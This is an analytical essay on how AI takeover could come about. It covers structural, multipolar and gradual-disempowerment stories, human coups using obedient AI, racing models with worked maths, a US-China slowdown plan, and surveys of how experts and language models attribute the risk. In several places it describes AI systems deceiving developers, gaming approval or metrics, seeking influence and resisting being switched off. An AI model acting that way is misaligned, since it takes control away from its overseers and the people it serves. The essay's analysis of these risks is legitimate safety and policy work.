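In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), AI policy researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that people usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. The two researchers added a third category, structure, for how a technology changes the situation that people and states are in. For example, if AI makes submarines easy to find, a state that relies on them to retaliate after a nuclear attack may feel that it has to strike first in a crisis, even though the software works perfectly and nobody has misused it. They compared this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

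Scheming would count as an accident in this division because the developers did not intend it, even though the AI system acts deliberately. The word "accident" can therefore mislead a reader who wants to know whether anyone aimed at the outcome.

Christiano's essay begins with a structural explanation. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can learn by trial and error to reduce the number of reported crimes, but whether it has prevented any crimes is much harder to measure. The easiest way to improve the figures may be to suppress complaints and give citizens a false sense of security. Similarly, investors who try to use their profits to improve the world might end up surrounded by advisers who only convince them that they are succeeding. People can correct the measures for a while, but as the systems become more complex, this also becomes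 a job for AI systems, which again pursue whatever is easy to measure.

Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", because there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time. He conceded that people could legitimately argue about whether the AI systems' aims were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. One could object that societies have lived with misleading statistics and self-serving companies for centuries. Christiano thought societies had coped because human reasoning was strong enough to steer them, but that it would lose this advantage against manipulation that constantly improves by trial and error.

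Companies also train models on people's judgements of whether an answer is good. These judgements are less crude than a count of reported crimes, but a model can still win a judge's approval without doing the job. Christiano, for example, distinguishes persuading someone from helping them find out what is true.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told a more detailed story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). "Multipolar" means that many AI systems or companies share power and none is in charge.

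The story begins with several software companies selling a management assistant that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff for them. Firms that allow this make deals faster than firms that wait for a person's approval, so the cautious ones have to follow or fall behind. After a while, highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mostly with each other. Together they can build almost anything without outside help, and Critch calls this network the production web.

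The remaining human workers retire on generous terms. Goods become so cheap that regulators who have to prove harm to consumers have no case. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content. By the time people are certain that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the factories for their basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. Production continues, gradually using up or destroying farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and the machines don't.

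Nobody in this story plots against anyone. If a conscientious director insisted on human approval for every deal, her company would lose its orders to the others, and the web would grow without it. Critch called this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it leads to much the same result whoever takes part.

Christiano thought that Critch overrated what competition could do by itself. People who own capital and have trustworthy AI systems can let those systems compete as hard as anyone else's and set aside only what humans need to live well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated company reinvests all its profits and grows 10,000-fold. An equally efficient company spends 5 percent of its profits on its human owners and reinvests the rest, so its growth rate is 5 percent lower. Over the same period, it grows by a factor of

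10,000^0.95 ≈ 6,300.

After that enormous expansion, it is still 63 percent as large as its rival, and its owners are anything but powerless.

The calculation assumes that the law still protects property and that the owners' AI systems do what the owners want. In the production web, every company's AI system is misaligned because its objectives are a by-product of training for productive business practices, and competition keeps the companies from stopping to fix this. The story shows how misalignment and competition can reinforce each other. Someone who expects companies to have trustworthy AI by then should find the story much less likely.

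### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if each AI system did what its users asked. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because of votes, strikes and boycotts, but mainly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

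In the United States, labour has received around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 percent. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies have to produce what people want. If AI systems do the work, most of that money stops going to workers. People might still live well on dividends or state payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. "Gradual Disempowerment" calls this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. People might get little warning from wages, which in the paper's simplified model rise in the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

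Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human communities. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as a small early example. Conversations with Sydney went viral and entered the training data of later models. Users could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of text.

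Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator has to worry that his soldiers will refuse an order. States that live on oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need its citizens even less. But Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, having built strong institutions before it found oil. Institutions can evidently survive a change in how the state earns its money, although Norway still needs people to do its work.

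Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can't be relied on to keep each other in check. If AI took people's jobs, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But that would move the problem from the economy to the state, which would no longer depend on its citizens' taxes even though they depended on it for their income. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

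Aligned AI systems would presumably warn their owners if the owners were about to lose all influence, but the argument about incentives suggests that a warning might not prevent it. If a company director believed the warning and kept her human staff, her competitors could replace theirs, undercut her prices and drive her out of business. Fishing fleets have emptied seas in much the same way, although every captain could see that the catch was shrinking.

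That shows that a warning might not be enough, but capable advisers could also draft an agreement between competing companies or states and check that everyone kept to it. Fishing nations have sometimes agreed on quotas that worked. People would still have to trust the advice. Greenblatt fears that a company might train a worried model to be more optimistic, and although he was talking about misalignment, the same concern applies here. The advice would also have to come while people still had enough economic and political power to enforce an agreement. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that this power could shrink, but they don't establish that people would lose it before they acted.

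A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because companies might be unable to keep financing ever larger data centres if most customers became too poor to buy anything or if citizens rebelled.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse the process if they regretted it. Once they have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, those employees do almost all the work in the world. They could stop any attempt to take the work back, and most would not want such an attempt to succeed. In this version, the process can start without anyone wanting power, but it ends with AI systems that would resist giving it up.

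### Sudden and cumulative disasters

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI catastrophes, such as a superintelligent system abruptly seizing control, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this kind of loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen outside the laboratory, through how societies adopt AI and whether they ensure that people can still afford to live.

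A disaster's speed doesn't show whether anyone intended it. A scheming AI could gain power gradually over decades, and in Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems, years of growing dependence end in a sudden collapse. An accumulative catastrophe also might not be an AI takeover, since the power grid, the banks and the government could all fail without any AI system gaining control.

### People who use AI to seize power

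A human who deliberately uses AI to seize power is a separate cause. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) class such cases as misuse, separate from misalignment and from systemic risks, which roughly correspond to structural causes. They treat races between developers as amplifying all three. A researcher who used this scheme would therefore not assign competition its own share of the risk, whereas one who followed Zwetsloot and Dafoe might. Grey and Segerie also warn that many risks don't fit neatly into one category.

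AI systems that do exactly what their user wants could be dangerous because they could replace the accomplices that anyone planning a coup has needed until now. Greenblatt told Patel that even a legitimate government has to find people willing to carry out its plans, and if the plans are villainous, some of them will refuse, stall or alert the public. A government staffed entirely by obedient AI systems would not have this problem, and it could ask them how to break the law or exploit powers that were legal but dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about soldiers and police.

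AI companies could build models that refuse to help people seize power. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, rules out such help. Greenblatt doubted that rules like this would restrain the people who matter most, because a government could override them. He also worried about giving models long-term values of their own. A model might seek power because it thought this would lead to a better world, and it might learn those values more thoroughly than the ban on taking over. A model with its own ethical values is less useful to a would-be dictator, but it could be more dangerous if those values were wrong. Efforts to prevent a human coup could therefore make an AI takeover more likely, and vice versa.

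Whether such a coup is an AI takeover depends on who holds control afterwards. If a general rules through AI systems that he can still switch off, a human has decisive control, so no AI takeover has occurred. His rule becomes an AI takeover if the systems stop obeying him, or if he dies and they keep enforcing his orders when nobody can change them. Wider definitions count the general's rule from the start. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk. In Christiano's 2023 estimates, a permanent human dictatorship would fall under the 15 percent for other ways of ruining the future, not the 22 percent for an AI takeover.

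Greenblatt's 35 to 40 percent answered a less precise question. Patel asked about anything that "we would categorize as takeover" if people were still around to recognise it. They had been discussing AI systems that act for themselves, so Greenblatt probably did not mean to include a takeover by a general with an obedient robot army, but Patel's wording doesn't exclude it.

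## How much does competition between companies and states raise the estimates?

In Greenblatt's main scenario, people at the AI companies sometimes discover that their AI systems have been deceiving them, but carry on because of "competitive pressures that mean people can't stop" (Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, August 2026). He also described a less dramatic effect of competition, in which companies might reduce cheating only until a model is good enough to use throughout the economy, and the remaining cheating could still cause serious incidents.

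The AI systems still have to be misaligned for this kind of takeover to happen. Competition adds to the risk by making people less willing to take precautions. Its effect on an estimate is therefore the difference between the risk when developers are rushed and the risk when they are not.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working as intended and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

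Suppose a careful team has a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.8, while its rival has a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.5. Their scores are −0.1 and 0, so the less capable team wins and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. If the careful team had lowered its safety level to just under 0.7, and its rival had not responded by lowering its own, the careful team would have won and the chance of a disaster would have been only slightly over 30 percent.

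How much risk a team will take depends on how much it minds losing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company can have high enmity without hating its rivals if it believes they would use powerful AI badly. This fits Jacob Coxon's account of Anthropic, in which staff felt locked in a race because they trusted no one else to act responsibly.

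The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If *μ* is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting precautions, but if *μ* is small, which team wins depends on how far each one cuts them.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*. If one of them lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, since the AI works with probability *s* and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by *e*. But the team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI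 more dangerous by *ε*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

At this point, which economists call a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its safety level if the others keep theirs. The probability of a disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

When *e* and *μ* both equal 1, the chance of a disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A team with many rivals will probably lose no matter what it does, so it has less reason to worry that its own AI would be unsafe if it won.

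### Why it can be dangerous to know a rival's progress

In the model, letting teams see how the others are doing usually raises the risk of disaster. Suppose that enmity is 1 and the leading team is ahead by 0.3. If it chooses a safety level of 0.3, its rival can't overtake it even by abandoning all precautions. At any higher level, the rival could win by cutting its own precautions far enough. The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead, so closer races are more dangerous. When *μ* is 1, the lead averages one third with two teams, which makes the chance of a disaster 67 percent. With five teams, the lead averages one sixth and the chance rises to 83 percent.

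The following table gives the probability of a disaster for *μ* = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity | What teams know about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everything | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everything | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity reduces the danger in every row, and removes it entirely for two teams that know nothing. Adding rivals increases the danger in all of these cases. Elsewhere in the model, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut precautions, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

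These percentages depend heavily on *μ*, and nobody knows its value for real AI companies, so they are not estimates of the chance of an AI takeover. If *μ* were 2 instead of 1, two bitter rivals who knew nothing about each other's capabilities would take every precaution. The model also assumes that the first AI determines the outcome and that precautions always slow development, although customers pay for models that don't cheat. It does show that rivals can accept a large risk of disaster even though none of them wants one. It also identifies three things to look for in the real race: how many serious competitors there are, how close they are to each other and how much each fears the others' success.

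### How much difference effort makes

Paul Christiano has estimated how much the risk depends on people's efforts to avoid it. In an online discussion in 2023, he put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15 percent, but said it would be more like 50 percent if nobody tried to avoid it. If that lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80 to 90 percent likely, assuming nothing else went wrong first.

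The 15 percent is an average over all futures, including those in which nobody tries, so it limits the probability he can give those futures. If he gave them a 30 percent chance, they would contribute 0.3 × 50 = 15 percentage points, leaving no risk in the others. If he gave them a 10 percent chance, they would contribute 5 points, a third of the total, and the risk in the other futures would be 10 / 0.9, or about 11 percent.

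Greenblatt has made a similar point without giving numbers. He told 80,000 Hours that people working on AI safety had focused too much on overly optimistic scenarios, and that it was reasonable to work on desperate and pessimistic ones "because that's where a lot of the risk lives".

Competition can't explain the whole gap between 15 and 50 percent. People might neglect the problem because they don't believe in it, and a monopoly could be as complacent as a company with rivals. Christiano also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption. For example, a company that trains its model to stop lying to customers is both improving its product and working on alignment, so it is unclear whether a world with no alignment effort would include that training.

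Christiano's opponent in the debate had given a figure of 95 percent, but on a different condition, that whatever companies and governments tried would prove insufficient. Assuming that the precautions won't be good enough naturally makes the estimated risk high. The two also disagreed about how hard the problem was. Christiano's opponent expected that a small team would soon be able to create superintelligence in secret without much computing power, so only drastic controls could prevent a disaster. Christiano thought that companies might solve the problem simply because they wanted a good product, or because their staff and leaders were moderately concerned. He suggested that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his probabilities.

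How much competition matters also depends on how hard alignment is. Competition adds the most risk if an extra year or two of work would be enough to solve alignment and a race would prevent anyone from taking that time. It matters less if alignment is so easy that even companies in a hurry will manage it, or so close to impossible that a careful monopoly would also fail, only later. People who agree about how fierce the race is can therefore still disagree about how much risk it adds.

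Christiano also questioned whether a takeover would follow if only some developers were careful. He imagined developers selling AI systems to police forces and armies, which would use them to enforce the law and win wars against competitors. In the racing model, nobody can contain a careless winner because the race is already over. If careful developers and their customers had most of the computing power, a careless company might do a great deal of damage without its AI systems taking over the world. But if progress is as fast as Greenblatt expects, a lead of a few months could give a bigger advantage than it does today, and the assumption that nobody can contain the winner would be closer to the truth.

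### A plan for the United States and China

If competition adds much of the risk, an agreement to slow down should remove much of it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement in detail. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments intervene to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The group earlier wrote AI 2027, a scenario about the near future of AI, but this time its "Plan A" is a recommendation, not a prediction. Greenblatt is one of the six authors named in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

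Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that racing to superintelligence could lead to mass unemployment, a third world war and AI systems that nobody can control. His co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than a single year. Companies in several countries would keep building more capable systems, but slowly enough to do it safely.

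Even in this slower scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan is meant both to give researchers time to solve alignment and to spread the power of the technology widely. But people would lose their importance as workers almost as quickly as in the stories of gradual disempowerment, so they would depend on the spread of power as much as on the time for alignment research.

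To enforce the agreement, the two countries would track AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the companies and factories that make these chips are all in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on one of them. The two governments would order the manufacturers to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records could lead inspectors to many of the others. The plan estimates that these methods would together account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. The plan also includes a deterrent that Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a counterpart to nuclear deterrence in which the targets are computers.

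AI research is harder to monitor than chips. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers would probably discover a method so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless. He wanted the law to restrict the publication of AI research, as American law has restricted publication about military radar and nuclear weapons. Defenders of the plan replied that it includes serious attempts to slow research on algorithms, and that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant warned that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's laboratories but published nothing, both governments would know how to build superintelligence, and each could run it without telling the other.

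Plan A relies on openness, while Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's progress usually makes a race more dangerous. These views are compatible because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' basic model can't make agreements. Teams that can make agreements need to see that the others are keeping them. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy could prevent the trust that an agreement requires.

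Plan A depends on governments adopting it, which its authors don't expect. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years at about 48 percent. If the second figure applies once an agreement exists, the chance that one is made and remains sound for ten years is between 1.6 percent (0.03 × 0.52) and 7.8 percent (0.15 × 0.52).

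Such a small chance of a lasting agreement has little effect on an overall estimate. If the risk of a takeover by 2040 were 40 percent without an agreement and zero with one, even the higher estimate of a 7.8 percent chance of agreement would only reduce the overall risk to 0.922 × 40, or about 37 percent. A forecaster can therefore believe that an agreement would prevent nearly every takeover and still give a figure like Greenblatt's 35 to 40 percent, because that figure mostly reflects the risk without one.

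Friedman objects that Plan A assumes the political change on which it depends. Plan A explains in detail how inspectors would find the chips, but not why two rival governments would let the inspectors in. This is a fair criticism of Plan A as a story about the future, but a weaker one of Plan A as a recommendation, since a policy can be worth proposing even if it will probably be rejected. The objection still matters to anyone who treats the existence of a workable plan as a reason to lower their estimate.

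### Signs of rivalry and restraint in 2026

Some statements by people in the industry in 2026, including Coxon's account of Anthropic, support the idea that companies can't easily stop by themselves. Greenblatt told Patel in August that AI companies had started to say they might need to manage the speed of progress and were not sure they could handle the problems in time. He compared this to the trustworthy AI systems in one of his scenarios, which ask humans for more time to align their successors. In both cases, those responsible for the problem ask someone else to slow things down.

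The same statements also count a little against the idea. The teams in the racing model never discuss the race, whereas a company that asks for a common limit has recognised that everyone is worse off without one, which is the first step towards an agreement. But a company can ask for a limit without giving anything up. And while the model's teams would want a limit on everyone only to avoid the disaster, a real company that is behind might also want a pause to catch up.

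Relations between the two governments are equally hard to interpret. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Two months later, Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel", which he called modest and pragmatic but vital. This seems to mean that each country would work on safety alongside the other without waiting for a treaty like the one in Plan A. This approach could spread precautions that barely slow development, such as better ways of testing models. It would do less to spread precautions that slow development a lot, because each country would still worry that the other was not taking them.

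Unofficial contacts have continued for much longer. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019. The talks have produced three reports on terminology alone. The work is slow, and the participants can't commit their governments to anything, but negotiators would need agreed definitions before they could write rules about what either country may build. The talks have continued through seven years of rivalry, which shows that rivalry doesn't rule out all cooperation on AI. They don't show whether the two countries could reach a much harder agreement that required either to give up its lead.

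### The risks of slowing down

A slowdown could also make a takeover more likely. In the first example from the racing model, the careful team lost to a more reckless one because it took more precautions. A company or country that slows down alone might lose its lead in the same way, and whoever cared least about safety would then build the first superintelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting development until it can continue safely. The paper acknowledges serious drawbacks: the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might reveal sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. It concludes that an agreement is still worthwhile because a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

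The worry about a less careful rival is strongest when only one side slows down. If both slow down, they may lose much less than they fear. In the earlier example, two teams that don't know anyone's capability each choose a safety level of 0.5. Because they cut their precautions equally, the more capable team still wins, as it would have if both had chosen total safety, but there is now a 50 percent chance of disaster. An agreement to choose total safety would remove that risk without favouring either team.

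This answer depends on both sides keeping the agreement. If inspectors found 98.5 percent of the existing chips, a government might use the other 1.5 percent for a secret project. A country that is ahead has more to lose from such cheating than one that is behind. If it suspects the other country of cheating, it may start cheating too, even if its suspicion is wrong.

An agreement could also make the eventual race more dangerous. In Plan A, most progress comes from adding computing power, while the two countries hold back better algorithms. One participant in the discussion of the plan pointed out that a breakthrough in algorithms would then have a much larger effect. The same would be true if the agreement collapsed and companies resumed research on algorithms with years' worth of additional chips. A different proposal in that discussion would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms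 improve, which its supporter thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The people who proposed Plan A also describe a stricter alternative, Plan S, and have said that it might even be better.

Plan A's defenders want alignment research to get ahead of AI capabilities while the agreement lasts, so that companies would know how to build safe systems if it ended and the race resumed. If researchers achieved little in that time, the agreement would only postpone the danger. An estimate with a deadline doesn't show whether a takeover would be prevented or only postponed, because a ten-year delay would reduce Greenblatt's probability of a takeover by 2040 even if the takeover then happened in 2045.

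## How do researchers divide the risk between competition, misaligned AI and human malice?

Knowing how much of the risk of an AI takeover comes from each cause would help a foundation decide whether to fund alignment research, safeguards against people who would misuse AI, or diplomacy to end the race. Greenblatt did not divide his 35 to 40 percent estimate by cause when he gave it to Patel, but researchers have asked about causes in three studies: one of AI risk researchers in 2020, one of a larger panel of experts in 2025 and one of language models in 2026. The studies used different categories and definitions of disaster, and none was specifically about a takeover by 2040.

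### AI risk researchers in 2020

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, sent questions to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had been the one:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly became capable of dominating the world.
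- Many AI systems had accidentally been trained to seek influence and then failed catastrophically, as in the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people cared about, as in the first half of that essay.
- Developments in AI led to or worsened a war between humans.
- Somebody deliberately misused AI outside such a war.
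- Something else happened.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "something else". The first three scenarios all involve misaligned AI, and the median of researchers' combined estimates for them was 50 percent. That is more than the sum of the three separate medians, which is at most 37.5 percent, because medians don't add up the way averages do.

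Most researchers thought some scenarios were much more likely than others, even though the medians were similar, but they disagreed about which ones. Almost two thirds gave 10 percent or less to at least three of the options, while every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one researcher. They also had little confidence in their answers. On a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die), the median researcher chose 2.

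These answers are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave them more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and their opinions were already changing. Sixty-nine percent said they considered the scenario with a single dominant AI system less likely than they had when they entered the field. The survey also had no separate option for competition between companies, which could have contributed to any of the scenarios. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios were not cleanly separated.

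Another problem was their broad definition of the catastrophe, which covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented it. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. Some researchers may therefore have counted more kinds of disaster than others when they divided up the risk.

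### What 272 experts expected by 2030

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to misaligned AI. For each risk in their own field, the experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be within five years.

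They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the risks closest to the causes of a takeover.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
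| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10 percent: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

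These figures include harms far smaller than an AI takeover, so the 17 percent for misaligned AI is not the probability of one. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused at least one million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. A computer worm that cost banks $100 billion and killed nobody would count, even if humans stayed in control throughout. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with much stricter thresholds, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030. Different people made those forecasts, so the thresholds may not explain the whole gap.

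The percentages are not shares of a total either. The 18 largest add up to more than 200 percent, partly because the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from an AI system's abilities, whether through misuse, misalignment or an accident, and Saeri and colleagues describe competition as a race that makes companies more likely to release unsafe systems. If a company rushed to release a misaligned model that then attacked a power grid, the disaster could belong under competition, misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The researchers did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

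Even the order of the risks is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals for competition (12 to 22 percent) and dangerous capabilities (17 to 26 percent) overlap. The experts also rated only risks they knew about, so a partly different group judged each one. On the panel, 125 members claimed expertise in misaligned AI and 68 in competition. People who specialise in a danger may worry about it more than others do.

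Mitigation reduced the figure for competition by about 10 percentage points, as much as for any other risk, and left it lower than the others in the table. This could mean that the experts think a race is comparatively easy to restrain. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" mitigation vague, so some experts may have imagined a treaty and others a few safety standards. The researchers also caution that high initial figures have more room to fall.

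When the experts from all fields chose the three risks that worried them most, 27 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. This category covers people using AI to do harm. AI might help a terrorist group kill a million people, but permanently ending human control of the world would be much harder. Human malice may therefore account for a larger share of the catastrophes in the Delphi study, which can happen soon and on a smaller scale, than of the takeovers Greenblatt had in mind.

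### The answers of 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked AI models from 33 developers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He took the wording, which sets no deadline, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and ran the experiment on 6 November 2026 for about $35. After he excluded models with invalid answers or missing data, 241 remained. Each model answered five times at every level of reasoning it offered.

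The models' median estimate was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question in 2023 agreed much less. The middle 90 percent of their estimates ranged from 0 to 70 percent, and their median was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent.

Kauk also asked each model to suppose that the disaster had happened and to choose its primary cause from four options, which he listed in random order. The shares below are for the models' default settings.

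| Primary cause | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI ("rogue AI") | 88% |
| Competitive pressure ("AI race") | 10% |
| Organisational failure | 1% |
| Malicious use | almost 0% |

In most of their runs, 221 of the 241 models chose loss of control, but this doesn't mean that they attributed 88 percent of the risk to it. Suppose a model attributes 40 percent of the risk to loss of control, 30 percent to a race, 20 percent to malice and 10 percent to organisational failure. If it has to name one cause, it will name loss of control every time. A thousand such models would produce a result of 100 percent for loss of control, although each attributed most of the risk to other causes. The result for malicious use is similarly uninformative. The researchers in 2020 gave deliberate misuse a median of at least 10 percent, but few might have chosen it if they had each had to name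 a single scenario.

There is also little reason to treat the models as 241 independent experts. Developers train them on human writing that includes arguments about AI risk, published polls and quite possibly the question Kauk used. In 18 percent of the answers, the explanation mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or the like. The models may therefore agree because they learned from similar texts, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

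Developers then train the models to give answers that people approve of, which could also push the models' estimates towards a moderate figure. A company could presumably train its model to answer 2 percent or 30 percent instead of 10 percent, without changing how likely a takeover is. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, and warns that AI systems may give people the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

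Two of his results don't look like simple averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (fragments of words) gave 7.0 percent, while one priced at $16 gave 13.2 percent. Models set to reason for longer gave roughly the same estimate but were slightly less certain of it. When Kauk asked each model for a range that it was 90 percent confident contained the probability, the top of the range was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum reasoning than at medium. Kauk suggests that capable models may be starting to draw on some knowledge of what they can do. Earlier research has found that models can partly predict which questions they will answer correctly.

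But this self-knowledge is limited, since a model can know that it can solve an equation without knowing whether its successors will take over. More capable models may also have learned more of the literature on AI risk, or retain it better. If self-knowledge raised the estimates, we might also expect newer models to give higher ones. They didn't, though their estimates agreed more closely with each other. As a better test, Kauk suggests removing published estimates from a model's training data and checking whether its answer stays the same.

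### Why the shares add up to more than 100 percent

All three studies treat causes as alternatives to some extent, but in many of the scenarios researchers worry about, several causes have to act together. Suppose that a takeover requires both a misaligned AI and a race that prevents its developers from repairing it in time. With invented numbers, let the probability of such an AI be 50 percent, and let the probability of such a race be 60 percent whether or not the AI is misaligned. Then

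P(takeover) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

The risk would fall to zero if researchers solved alignment, which would make the first factor zero, or if governments ended the race, which would make the second zero. Misalignment and competition therefore each account for all 30 percentage points. Their contributions add up to 200 percent of the risk because both include the same 30 points.

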